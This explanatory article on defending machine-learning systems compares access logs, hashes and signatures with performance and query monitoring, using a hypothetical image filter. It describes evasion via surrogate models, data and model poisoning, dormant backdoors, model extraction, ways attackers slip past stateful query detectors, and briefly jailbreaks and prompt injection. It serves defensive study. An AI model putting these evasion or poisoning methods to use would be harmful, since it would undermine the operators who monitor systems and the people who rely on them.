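# Detecting attacks on AI systems: intrusion monitoring and performance monitoring compared

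## How AI systems are attacked and what can be monitored

Most AI systems rely on machine learning. Engineers collect examples of a task and run a program that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit the examples. An attacker can interfere with the examples, the model, or the inputs it later receives. The system's operator can look for traces of an intruder in the datasets, code and files behind the system, and for errors in the system's behaviour that may be signs of an attack.

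*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, put intrusion detection for AI assets on the policy agenda. The computer scientist Christo Wilson's only quibble with the report was its term "AI attack". He pointed out that security researchers usually call the field adversarial machine learning, or just adversarial learning (*Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center*, Boston Global Forum, 2019).

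### An image filter, from collection to use

Suppose a company sells an image filter to social networks and website owners. They send it pictures through an online interface, and it labels each one "allowed" or "banned". Platforms rely heavily on filters like this. Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, and according to Comiter, algorithms had flagged 96% of them. Anyone whose pictures the filter blocks has a reason to get around it.

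The company first gathers some pictures from public websites, licenses others, and pays contractors to label each one as allowed or banned. A *training asset* is anything the company uses to build the filter: datasets, labels, code, software packages, model files and the storage that holds them. During collection, the assets are the pictures, the labels, and the scripts that fetch and sort them. Much of this is outside the company's control. Lohn (2020) points out in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that attackers can alter the public data that developers start from without touching the developers' own machines.

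The company then stores the pictures and labels and keeps them so it can retrain the filter as new kinds of pictures appear. Such datasets routinely contain millions of samples, too many for anyone to look through by eye. The assets at this step are the dataset, its backups, and the storage accounts that give access to both.

During training, a program passes the stored pictures through the model and adjusts the model's parameters so that its answers move closer to the labels. The company probably didn't write most of this program. It downloads open-source packages, and it may well start from a model that somebody else has trained. So the assets now include the training code, the packages, the borrowed model and the finished model file, which someone can copy, edit or replace like any other file.

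Finally the company loads the model file onto the servers behind its interface. Customers send pictures and get back a verdict, often with a confidence score. The interface generates two records that did not exist before: the query record, which shows who sent which pictures and when, and the system's outputs. Outsiders never see the model itself. (That is a convenient feature of the example. A company that ships its model inside a car or a phone gives every buyer a copy to take apart.)

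### Input attacks, poisoning attacks and backdoors

An *input attack*, also called an evasion attack, uses an input crafted to make an otherwise sound model err. The crafted input is called an adversarial example. Lohn demonstrated the attack on a common image classifier, using a photograph of Georgetown's Healy Hall. The classifier first labeled the photograph "castle" with 85.8% confidence, a reasonable answer because it had no category for universities. After a series of pixel changes too slight for people to notice easily, it answered "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and about a second to run, but it required an exact copy of the classifier. An equivalent attack on the image filter would make it label a banned picture "allowed", though the picture would look unchanged to a person.

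That attack leaves the filter itself unchanged, whereas in a *poisoning attack* the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for the field, distinguishes the two by timing. Poisoning happens while the model is learning, and evasion happens after the owner has deployed it. The report also separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. An intruder who relabels a few thousand banned pictures as allowed is poisoning the data, while one who edits the finished model file is poisoning the model, which the company cannot prevent by checking its dataset.

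Some poisoning ruins the model for everyone, and some targets a few chosen pictures. Backdoor poisoning matters most for detection. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. If the trigger were a small square of white pixels in the corner of a picture, the backdoored filter would still block banned pictures, except those with the square. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise ordinary users would set it off and somebody would get suspicious.

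Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untampered inputs that the model handles correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the behaviour sought. An attacker wants both to be high, and experiments on backdoored models measure how often that is possible. A backdoor planted through the data requires someone to gain access to the training data first and then, perhaps months later, to the input, to show the model the trigger. The defender therefore has two chances to notice the attack.

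Language models are open to similar attacks. A user may word a prompt to get around the model's restrictions (a jailbreak), or an outsider may hide instructions in a web page that the model will read (indirect prompt injection). Both attacks work through the input. Poisoning works in much the same way on language models as on the image filter. The image filter is a simpler example because it has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

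### Theft and tampering

An intruder who reaches a training asset can copy it or change it, and the two leave different evidence. *Theft* leaves the original unchanged. If someone copies the filter's dataset, the filter gives the same answers as before, and the only evidence is whatever the storage service recorded about the copying. *Tampering* changes the asset itself, so the company can find evidence of it by comparing the asset with an older version, if it has one.

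Theft mostly helps with input attacks, while tampering is how a poisoning attack gets into the model. Someone who has the model file can run it privately and alter pictures until one gets through. Comiter describes the methods as textbook optimisation, with public software to carry them out. Someone who has only the dataset can train a *surrogate model*, a copy or imitation of the target, and prepare attacks on it out of the owner's sight. Pictures that fool the surrogate have a good chance of fooling the original. Lohn notes that it is harder to force a particular wrong answer without the real model. An attacker who wants a classifier to label a picture of Healy Hall a triceratops might only get some other wrong label. This difficulty doesn't protect a filter that only allows or blocks pictures, because any wrong answer about a banned picture lets it through.

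The split is not exact. Poisoners also benefit from theft, because they often need to test the poison on a model of their own, and the real dataset is the best one to train it on. Attackers can also copy a model without breaking into a server. In *model extraction*, the attacker poses as a customer, sends pictures, records the answers and trains an imitation on them. According to Lohn, a few hundred or a few thousand queries can be enough to work out how a model behaves. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on data and models, adds that an extracted copy can help the attacker recover private training data or produce adversarial examples. But one attack doesn't always help the next, and the survey also cites an experiment in which a backdoor made later extraction of the same model less effective.

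### Four stages and their traces

Dividing an attack into four stages helps with detection. During *preparation*, the attacker learns about the filter, collects similar pictures and models, and rehearses. During *access*, the attacker reaches an asset or the model, whether with a stolen password or an ordinary customer account. During *planting*, the attacker changes the data, code or model file. During *use*, the attacker submits the crafted picture, or the one with the trigger, and gets the wrong answer back.

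*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, divides attacks more finely. Its 2026 version has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. One of them, attack staging, covers both training surrogate models and poisoning the target model. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this work offline, where it is difficult to stop. Separating the two makes sense here because a surrogate can stay on the attacker's own computer, while poisoning has to alter the owner's model.

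Few attacks go through all four stages in order. An input attack skips planting. A thief needs access first and prepares afterwards, using the stolen copy. The table lists the traces that each stage may leave for the image filter.

| Stage | Access logs | Stored files | Query record | System's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Downloads of published datasets or models, if the company hosts them | None | Test pictures, often many near-copies of one picture | Answers to the tests |
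| Access | Unfamiliar logins; bulk copying | None, if the intruder only copies | Heavy, systematic querying, if the attacker extracts the model | Nothing unusual |
| Planting | Writes to the dataset, code or model file | Altered pictures, labels, code or model | None | Possibly more errors after retraining |
| Use | None | None | The crafted picture, or the picture with the trigger | A banned picture marked "allowed" |

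Several of these traces are weaker evidence of an attack than they look. MITRE observes that a victim who hosts the files in the first row on its own servers has some information about who downloaded them. But most of those who download a public dataset are students and other companies. The writes in the third row may look normal if the attacker put the poisoned pictures on a public website and waited for the company's own script to collect them. The near-copies in the query record are also ambiguous. In Comiter's example, a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times could be a developer testing new software or an attacker looking for a version that gets through.

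### What an operator can watch

*Intrusion monitoring* means watching training assets for unauthorised access or change, and covers the traces in the two left-hand columns. It uses three main tools. Access logs record who opened, copied or wrote to a file. A file fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even a single pixel or label. Records of origin show where each picture came from, who labelled it and which script brought it in. Only the logs can reveal a theft, because copying a file doesn't change its fingerprint.

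This is ordinary computer security applied to unusual files. Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks on the platforms that host AI systems as a matter for traditional cybersecurity and leave them out of their taxonomy. A company may therefore have one team that guards the servers and another that understands how models fail, and the first team may not realise that a folder of pictures needs the same protection as a list of passwords.

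*Performance monitoring* means watching a system's errors, outputs and inputs for anything unusual for that system. The company might run the filter every night on a fixed set of pictures whose right answers it knows, track the daily share of "banned" verdicts, and search the query record for long runs of near-identical pictures. Comiter discusses that last check together with intrusion detection, but it belongs under performance monitoring because the operator is watching the system's inputs.

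A *performance anomaly* is any departure from normal behaviour, whatever its cause. It can come from an attack, a broken server or *drift*, which is a change over time in the inputs, or in the right answers to them, without any attack. For example, if a new style of cartoon becomes popular and the filter starts banning it by mistake, its error rate rises. Some attackers want the operator to see the errors. Comiter describes attacks that set off a barrage of false alarms so that the owner loses faith in the system and switches it off.

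*Data screening* is a separate check that examines the content of training examples for signs of poisoning, whoever supplied them. Suppose a contractor with a valid password uploads a batch of mislabelled pictures. The logs show an authorised user at work, and the company computes its fingerprints from files that are already bad. Screening might still catch the batch, because it compares the pictures with their labels and with the rest of the dataset. It has trouble with clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker has no control over the labels and works only through the pictures, so a reviewer who checks each label against its picture may find nothing to correct. Screening also flags many honest mistakes, because tired labellers and faulty sensors regularly put wrong examples into large datasets, and a wrong label doesn't show whether someone put it there deliberately.

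## Why an attack can go unnoticed

An operator running all of these monitors can still miss an attack. The attacker can do much of the work on their own computer, and the operator's servers may receive only a handful of the attacker's pictures among millions of others.

### Practising on a surrogate model

Someone who wants to get a banned picture past the image filter needs a model to practise on. The company's own model or dataset would be best, but Comiter points out that an attacker who has neither can compile a similar dataset and train a surrogate on it. The company would see almost nothing of this work. Comiter also observes that even hacking a military system might not trigger any notification if the attacker only wants to learn which datasets or tools it uses.

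Errors often transfer from a surrogate to the original because two models that learned the same task tend to draw the line between "allowed" and "banned" in similar places. If an attacker alters a picture just enough to cross the line in one model, it often crosses the line in the other too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a model whose workings the researchers couldn't see.

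The researchers used MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and got back a classifier with an accuracy of 94.97%. They then acted as outsiders who could send an image and read the label but knew nothing about the model's design. They wrote 100 digits of their own on a laptop trackpad, had the classifier label them, and trained a surrogate classifier on the labels. A program then altered each image slightly, in a direction that changed the surrogate's output, and the researchers sent the altered images to MetaMind for labelling too. Each round doubled the collection, so after six rounds they had 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 labelled images.

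The surrogate read only 67% of digits correctly. But when the researchers altered test digits to fool it, MetaMind's classifier also misread 78.72% of them. That rate rose to 84.24% when they started with 150 digits from a standard test set instead of their own handwriting. People could still read the altered digits.

Papernot and colleagues tested nine surrogate designs against a target of their own. The share of altered digits that also fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76% depending on the design, though they call the design's effect limited. An attacker can train several surrogates and keep the best one, but identifying it may take some queries to the real target.

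Later the same year, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used far fewer queries in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They sent only 800 to the target model, a number that is easy to overlook on a busy interface. Their adversarial examples fooled a classifier on Amazon's service 96.19% of the time and one on Google's 88.94% of the time.

These experiments are good evidence that the method can work against a hidden model, but they don't show how often it would get past a modern image filter, because they are ten years old and MetaMind's classifier only had to tell ten digits apart. A filter that changes often is also harder to attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop, notes that an attack may not work on every version of a model if the owner keeps retraining it or adapts it separately to each device.

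The attack on MetaMind left a trace because the researchers needed the service to label thousands of images. An attacker who already has labelled pictures doesn't need to send any for labelling. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) calls this a zero-query attack and describes it as surprisingly effective though not completely reliable. If it works on the first try, the only trace in the company's query record is the finished picture, marked "allowed".

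### Comparing each query with earlier ones

An attacker without a usable surrogate has to practise on the filter itself, which is much easier to notice. One family of attacks starts from a picture the filter allows and changes it in small steps towards the banned one, checking that the filter still allows it. To choose each step, the attacker sends a set of slightly different versions and sees how the verdict changes. These queries fill the query record with nearly identical pictures.

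Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that looks for such clusters. It stores each account's recent queries for a limited time. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the stored pictures that are most similar to it and works out the average distance to them. If the average is too small, it flags the query as a possible attack. In symbols, let E(q) be the new picture after conversion into a short list of numbers, and let x₁ to xₖ be the k nearest stored pictures. The detector flags q when

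(1/k) × Σ ‖E(q) − E(xᵢ)‖ < δ

where δ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

A separate neural network, the encoder E, converts each picture into numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike to people. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could evade a simpler check, which compares pixels directly, by rotating or shifting the picture slightly, because this changes many pixels at once. This check would also require the company to keep a full copy of every picture its customers sent, which takes up storage and puts the customers' privacy at risk.

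The choice of threshold determines how often the detector flags honest customers. Chen and colleagues set it so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the pictures if somebody submitted the whole training set in random order. Some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples had accepted about 5%. Even so, 0.1% of 10 million queries is 10,000 flags, and the researchers concede that an operator may need a lower rate. They ran their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Real customers would probably trigger flags more often than a random stream of such pictures, since people often upload several shots of the same scene.

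The detector makes attacks harder but not impossible. Chen and colleagues assume that the company cancels an account after a detection, either at once or, to hide which picture triggered the detection, after a random number of further queries. The attacker then has to open another account, perhaps with another credit card or phone number. The researchers therefore measure success by how many times the detector catches the attacker before the attack works, which is also the number of accounts the attacker uses up.

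*Blacklight* (2020), which describes a rival detector, points out that the earlier detector catches only a small proportion of the queries in an attack because it clears its memory after each detection. A persistent attacker with many accounts can therefore carry on. Blacklight reduces the computation needed by comparing hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from each picture. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, but a detector can achieve this without flagging every query.

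*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains how later attacks defeated such detectors, for example by adjusting the direction and size of each step so that the queries stay just far enough apart. In response, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) examines the model's answers as well as the pictures. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the answers form a pattern over time, which may remain even when the pictures no longer look suspiciously alike. The researchers' tests included attacks designed to evade detection, but since earlier detectors were defeated, attackers may also find a way around this one.

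Detectors of this kind may also catch someone building a surrogate. In the MetaMind experiment, for instance, each new digit was a slight alteration of an earlier one. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no query detector can detect a zero-query attack, because there is no series of queries to examine. They suggest combining their detector with a model trained to resist adversarial examples that transfer from other models.

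### One picture, a hundred times

Suppose the image filter's detector flags Comiter's customer, who has sent a hundred versions of one picture. The customer could be an attacker, or a developer sending the picture at different sizes and levels of compression to check that the upload works. In either case, the detector receives a tight cluster of similar pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* gives the same reason for distrusting detectors that compare pictures one pair at a time: harmless queries are sometimes very similar.

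The company can look for other clues. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same file, an attacker would learn nothing by resending it, so exact repeats suggest a test. It would be more suspicious if the pictures differed slightly, all showed banned material, and stopped arriving as soon as one got past the filter. But developers also stop when a test succeeds, and they have good reason to test a filter with banned material.

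If the filter wrongly bans an ordinary customer's holiday photograph, the customer may crop it, brighten it and upload it again until the filter accepts it. Like an attacker, the customer is deliberately changing an input to get a different verdict. Musser and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with facial recognition, where it is hard to tell whether a person who wears sunglasses is attacking the system or just wearing sunglasses.

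Comiter wants operators to switch to their response plan as soon as they learn that somebody is preparing an attack, but a hundred similar pictures are weak evidence for taking that step. A sensible company would probably first ask the customer what they were doing, and an attacker can claim to be a developer. A careful attacker can also avoid being asked by spreading the pictures over twenty accounts, because Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate history for each account and would have only five pictures to compare in each.

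### Why attackers may hold back

Each time attackers use a method that works, they risk losing it. A user may report the banned picture, and the company may then retrain the filter on it. An attacker who wants the method to keep working will therefore use it sparingly.

Comiter expects military attackers to be especially careful. They wouldn't want their opponent to find out that its systems were vulnerable, so they might save an attack for a situation of extreme importance. In that case the defender would see no warning in the system's performance until after the most serious breach. Comiter adds that traditional cyberattacks pose the same problem.

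Some attackers can't be patient. A spammer who earns a little from each picture needs to get thousands of them through. Musser and colleagues report that experts at a workshop suspected attacks would be most common where private hackers could make money or states could gain a strategic advantage. The hackers have more reason to use a method heavily, which makes them easier to notice, while the states have more reason to wait. Waiting is also risky, because if the owner retrains the model often, a weakness may disappear before the attacker uses it.

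A backdoor may be better suited to a delayed attack, because the attacker planted the weakness deliberately and it can remain for as long as the owner keeps using the model. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls this dormant poisoning. The backdoor activates under a specific condition, such as a visual pattern on the attacker's vehicles or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in wartime. Backdoored models often keep their accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so they pass routine peacetime tests, which never include that condition.

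The failures may be hard to recognise even after the backdoor is active. Hershkovitz expects them to look like ordinary drift or unexpected error, which would slow any investigation and make it easier for the attacker to deny responsibility. War would make this worse because equipment breaks and the surroundings change quickly, so operators would have plenty of innocent explanations for a sudden rise in errors.

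Hershkovitz's chapter on dormant poisoning cites no incident of it, and the attack would be difficult to carry out. The attacker has to guess, perhaps years in advance, which model the opponent will use and what it will encounter, and must then be able to produce the trigger on demand. The backdoor also has to survive every update, and the attacker can't easily check that it has without setting it off. But Hershkovitz points out that organisations reuse models and pass them on to each other, so a backdoor planted in one system can spread to many without further effort.

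### Twenty attacks among ten million pictures

According to Comiter, a cyberattack that steals masses of data or shuts a system down is hard to miss, but a picture that gets past a content filter just appears on the website. Invented figures show how little a rare attack changes the numbers an operator might be watching.

Say the image filter receives 10 million pictures a month and 20 of them are successful attacks. Staff review 1% of the pictures, chosen at random. Each attack has a 99% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all 20 escape is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The chance that the staff review at least one attack is

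1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To raise this to 95%, they would have to review about 14% of the pictures, or 1.4 million a month. At five seconds each, that would take about twelve people.

If the attacker keeps going at the same rate for a year, there will be 240 attacks, and the chance of reviewing at least one rises to about 91%. But the staff also have to recognise it as an attack. If the filter normally gets 2% of pictures wrong, the monthly sample of 100,000 pictures contains about 2,000 ordinary mistakes. A reviewer who comes across an attack sees one more banned picture that the filter allowed, and may correct the verdict without suspecting anything.

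Watching the total number of errors works no better. At an error rate of 2%, the filter makes about 200,000 errors a month, and this number varies by chance even when nothing is wrong. If each picture has the same independent chance of an error, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

√(10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 443

The attacker's 20 extra errors equal about 0.05 standard deviations. An attacker could get more than 1,300 pictures through in a month before the error total rose by three standard deviations, a common threshold for an alarm.

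A real company would find the attack even harder to detect. It doesn't know how many errors the filter makes, because nobody has checked all 10 million pictures. If it estimates the total by multiplying the errors in its 1% sample by 100, the standard deviation is about 4,400 errors. Drift could also hide the attack. If the error rate rose from 2% to 2.01% because users had started posting a new kind of cartoon, that would add 1,000 errors, fifty times as many as the attacker caused.

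The result depends on what the company counts and how many pictures it handles. The table uses the same 20 attacks and 2% error rate but different numbers of pictures. The second row shows the case where 1% of the 10 million pictures are banned and the company counts only the errors on those.

| Pictures counted | Number a month | Normal errors | Standard deviation | 20 extra errors, in standard deviations |
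|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 443 | 0.05 |
| Banned pictures only | 100,000 | 2,000 | 44 | 0.45 |
| All pictures at a much smaller company | 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 1.4 |

Counting only the errors that an attacker would want makes the attacks about ten times easier to see, but they are still well within normal variation. Even at the small company, 20 extra errors wouldn't trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations. But its staff could check all 10,000 pictures in about 14 hours and look at each of the 220 errors.

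## The case for monitoring training data, models and tools

The company that owns the image filter can learn almost nothing from 20 extra errors among 200,000. But if the attacker stole the filter's model and used it to learn how to fool the filter, the company had an earlier and much better chance to notice the attack when someone copied the file.

Comiter wants operators to use that chance by detecting immediately when an unauthorised party opens a dataset or model, so that they can start responding before the attacker strikes. Where the files sit in one central store, ordinary intrusion detection is enough. Comiter complained in 2019 that many organisations encrypted their passwords but protected datasets and models poorly, treating them as "soft" assets, because few people knew that a thief could use them to prepare an attack.

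The warning doesn't depend on how well the attacker hides the later attack. Suppose an intruder copies the filter's model file in March and uses it in June to alter a banned picture so slightly that no reviewer could tell. The alert in March is about an unfamiliar account reading the file, and skill at altering pictures doesn't help the intruder avoid it. The company also gets three months to respond, while an alarm about wrong verdicts can only come after the attack has begun.

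This monitoring only works if the attacker touches something the company is watching. It can't detect someone who builds a surrogate model from their own pictures, or who extracts the model from a car they bought or a drone they captured. Comiter calls for new methods of detecting intrusions on such devices.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Comiter recommends that operators of critical systems share no data by default, and admits that this conflicts with established practice. The US government's 2016 research plan for AI called for agencies to share data, and outsiders who check a system for bias often need its dataset and model. Comiter suggests leaving such audits to a trusted third party. But if a company has published its dataset, an alert about unauthorised copying is useless, so the case for intrusion monitoring is strongest for private files that few people need to open.

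### Tools for detecting theft and tampering

A company can only monitor files it knows about, so it needs an *inventory* of its datasets, models, packages and access keys that lists where every copy is and who is responsible for it. The inventory shows where other monitoring tools are missing, though it can't detect theft or tampering by itself. For example, an engineer may have left a backup of the filter's dataset in an old storage account. That backup would be as useful to a thief as the original, and probably nobody reads the account's logs.

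*Access logs* can reveal both theft and tampering because they record reads as well as writes. To set up an alert, the company decides what is normal for each account. If a labeller usually opens about 500 pictures a day, a simple daily limit would catch the labeller's account opening 400,000 in one night. A thief who stayed at 500 a day would need about five and a half years to copy a million pictures, but an attacker can train a useful surrogate model on much less than the whole dataset.

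Limits on volume don't protect the model, which may be a single file that a thief needs to read only once. The company can instead list the few accounts that need the file and raise an alert when any other account opens it. The training program reads the whole dataset every time the company retrains the filter, so a thief who takes over the program's account can copy everything during what looks like a normal run. The copy still has to leave the company's network, and a large outgoing transfer at that moment would be suspicious.

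Logs are also less useful when several people or programs share an account. The draft *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests giving each training pipeline and each monitoring program its own identity, with access only to the datasets and models it needs. An intruder with administrator rights may still erase the log, so the company should send each entry to a separate server as soon as the system writes it.

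*File fingerprints*, or cryptographic hashes, reveal tampering but not theft. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The company computes the hashes while it trusts the files, stores them somewhere safe, and later recomputes them to check for changes.

*Digital signatures* protect the list itself. The signer has two linked keys, one private and one public. A program combines the private key with the list's own hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. A signature therefore reveals tampering, including the replacement of a whole file, but not theft. Developers can sign models in the same way, which lets a company that downloads one check that nobody swapped it in transit. The signature doesn't show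 that the model is safe, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

A *record of changes* also reveals tampering and can show which account was responsible. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which advises that whoever changes the data should sign the new version. If an engineer permanently crops a picture, for example, the database should store the cropped version as a new entry and document the change. The agencies also recommend an append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not edit old ones.

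One way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. If the ledger has 100 entries and someone edits the 40th, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole ledger could recompute them all, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The ledger won't raise an alarm when a contractor with a valid key uploads bad pictures, but if someone becomes suspicious later, the company can use it to find everything that contractor uploaded.

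*Decoy files* mainly reveal theft. The company places a file with a tempting name, such as "filter_model_final_backup", where an intruder would probably look, and raises an alert whenever anyone opens it. Employees have no reason to open it, so an alert deserves attention even if only one file was opened. An alert on writes would also reveal some tampering. But backup programs and search tools open every file they find, so the company has to exclude them or it will get an alert every night. Decoys also fail against an insider who knows which file is the real model. The company can also store a fake password among the files, which triggers an alert if someone tries to log in with it, even if they copied the files to another computer first.

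*Checks on software packages* reveal tampering with the tools. The company records the version and hash of every package that its training program uses, and the installer refuses any package that doesn't match. This stops someone from replacing an approved package, but it won't help if a package or update was already malicious when the company approved it. Scanners can compare packages with public lists of known problems, but they miss problems that nobody has reported. Package checks don't directly detect theft, but a malicious package may copy the dataset while the training program is running, and the access log will show only the program's usual account.

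### A million files, 200 of them altered

Suppose the filter's dataset contains a million pictures of 200 kilobytes each, or 200 gigabytes. When the company finishes collecting them, a program computes the hash of every picture and writes a list with one line per file. The hashes take up only 32 megabytes. The head of the data team signs the list with a private key that is kept off the storage servers. Some weeks later an intruder alters 200 of the pictures.

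Before the next training run, the company's program checks the signature on the list, recomputes all the hashes and compares them with the list. It also looks for files that are missing from the storage or from the list. The report reads:

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Match the list | 999,800 |
| Don't match the list | 200 |
| On the list but missing | 0 |
| In storage but not on the list | 0 |

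The last line is necessary because an intruder who adds 200 poisoned pictures leaves every listed file unchanged. The company also has to include the labels. If it keeps them all in one file and someone changes 200 of them, the report would show only that the file was altered, not which labels were wrong.

At a reading speed of 500 megabytes a second, going through the pictures takes about seven minutes. The altered files make up only 0.02% of the dataset, but that doesn't matter, because the program checks every file and would report a single changed pixel. The chance that any of the 200 altered files matches its old hash by accident is about

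200 × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵

which is effectively zero. If people reviewed a random 1% of the pictures instead, they would have about an 87% chance of coming across at least one altered picture. On average they would see two of the 200, and they might not notice anything wrong with either.

The report lists the 200 files but doesn't show who changed them or why. It would look the same if an engineer had compressed 200 pictures to save space. The access log may show which account wrote to the files, and an older copy would show what changed.

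Now suppose a contractor uploaded the 200 poisoned pictures before the company made its list. Every later check would still find a million matches, because a match shows only that nobody has changed the file since then. This is why the NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations to screen a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to sign it on arrival. Data crawled from the web is even harder to check, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

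The program also reports a million matches if the intruder edits the list, replacing 200 lines with the hashes of the altered pictures. If the list was signed, the edited version fails the signature check, and the company knows that something is wrong. It still needs a clean copy of the list to find out which pictures changed. An intruder who has stolen the private key can sign the edited list so that it passes the check. Someone who controls the checking program doesn't need the key, since they can make the program print whatever they like.

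An intruder may also try to restore an old version of the data. Suppose the company finds 200 poisoned pictures, removes them and signs a new list. If the intruder then restores the poisoned pictures together with the old list, the old signature is still valid. The company can guard against this by numbering its lists and storing the latest number separately.

The timing of checks also matters, because someone could alter the pictures on Monday, let the company train on them on Tuesday, and put the originals back on Wednesday. A check on Thursday would find nothing wrong, although the company had already trained the filter on the altered pictures. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend verifying the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database.

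### Current guidance

The joint advice from the NSA and its partners is the most specific about files and signatures. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a baseline standard from the European standards organisation, covers more of the same ground as a company's security rules would. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the choice of word matters for monitoring:

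| Task | Wording |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets and how they depend on each other | shall |
| Track and authenticate assets and control their versions | shall |
| Publish hashes of model components released to others | shall |
| Document how public training data was obtained and used | shall |
| Record the source of training data and when it was collected | should |
| Log what the system and its users do | shall |
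| Analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour | should |

An operator could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. Unread logs would help a later investigation but wouldn't give the early warning that Comiter wants. According to the ETSI standard, developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". If somebody reports a website as poisoned, a developer can use the source records to check whether material from it ended up in the dataset.

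NIST is working on two documents. One of them, the draft that recommends separate identities, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems that make predictions. It says that monitoring tools should track interactions with all the datasets and algorithms used to develop a model, and that alerts should go to staff according to how severe the alerts are. It also adds a control against copying information out of the system. NIST's ordinary baseline for systems of moderate importance doesn't include that control, so an organisation that follows only the baseline may have a gap in its defences against model theft.

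The overlays are far from finished. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the latest document listed. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

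The other document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations should keep inventories of their models, datasets and access keys, and verify the origin and integrity of data as rigorously as they do for software and hardware. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

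### Legal duties and adoption

Most of this guidance is voluntary. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guidance. NIST says organisations don't have to use its overlays. The word "shall" in ETSI's standard binds only companies that have agreed to follow the standard, for example in a contract. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard.

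NIST's draft profile is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. A company that lost its model to an attacker might then have to explain in court why it had no alerts on the model file. Courts may decide otherwise.

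*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article also covers attacks on confidentiality, which could include the theft of a model. It doesn't mention hashes or access logs, and it lets providers choose solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider might argue that screening data and testing the finished model are enough, although neither would detect a theft.

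The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or biometrics, the original date was 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the separate requirements that Article 55 sets for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

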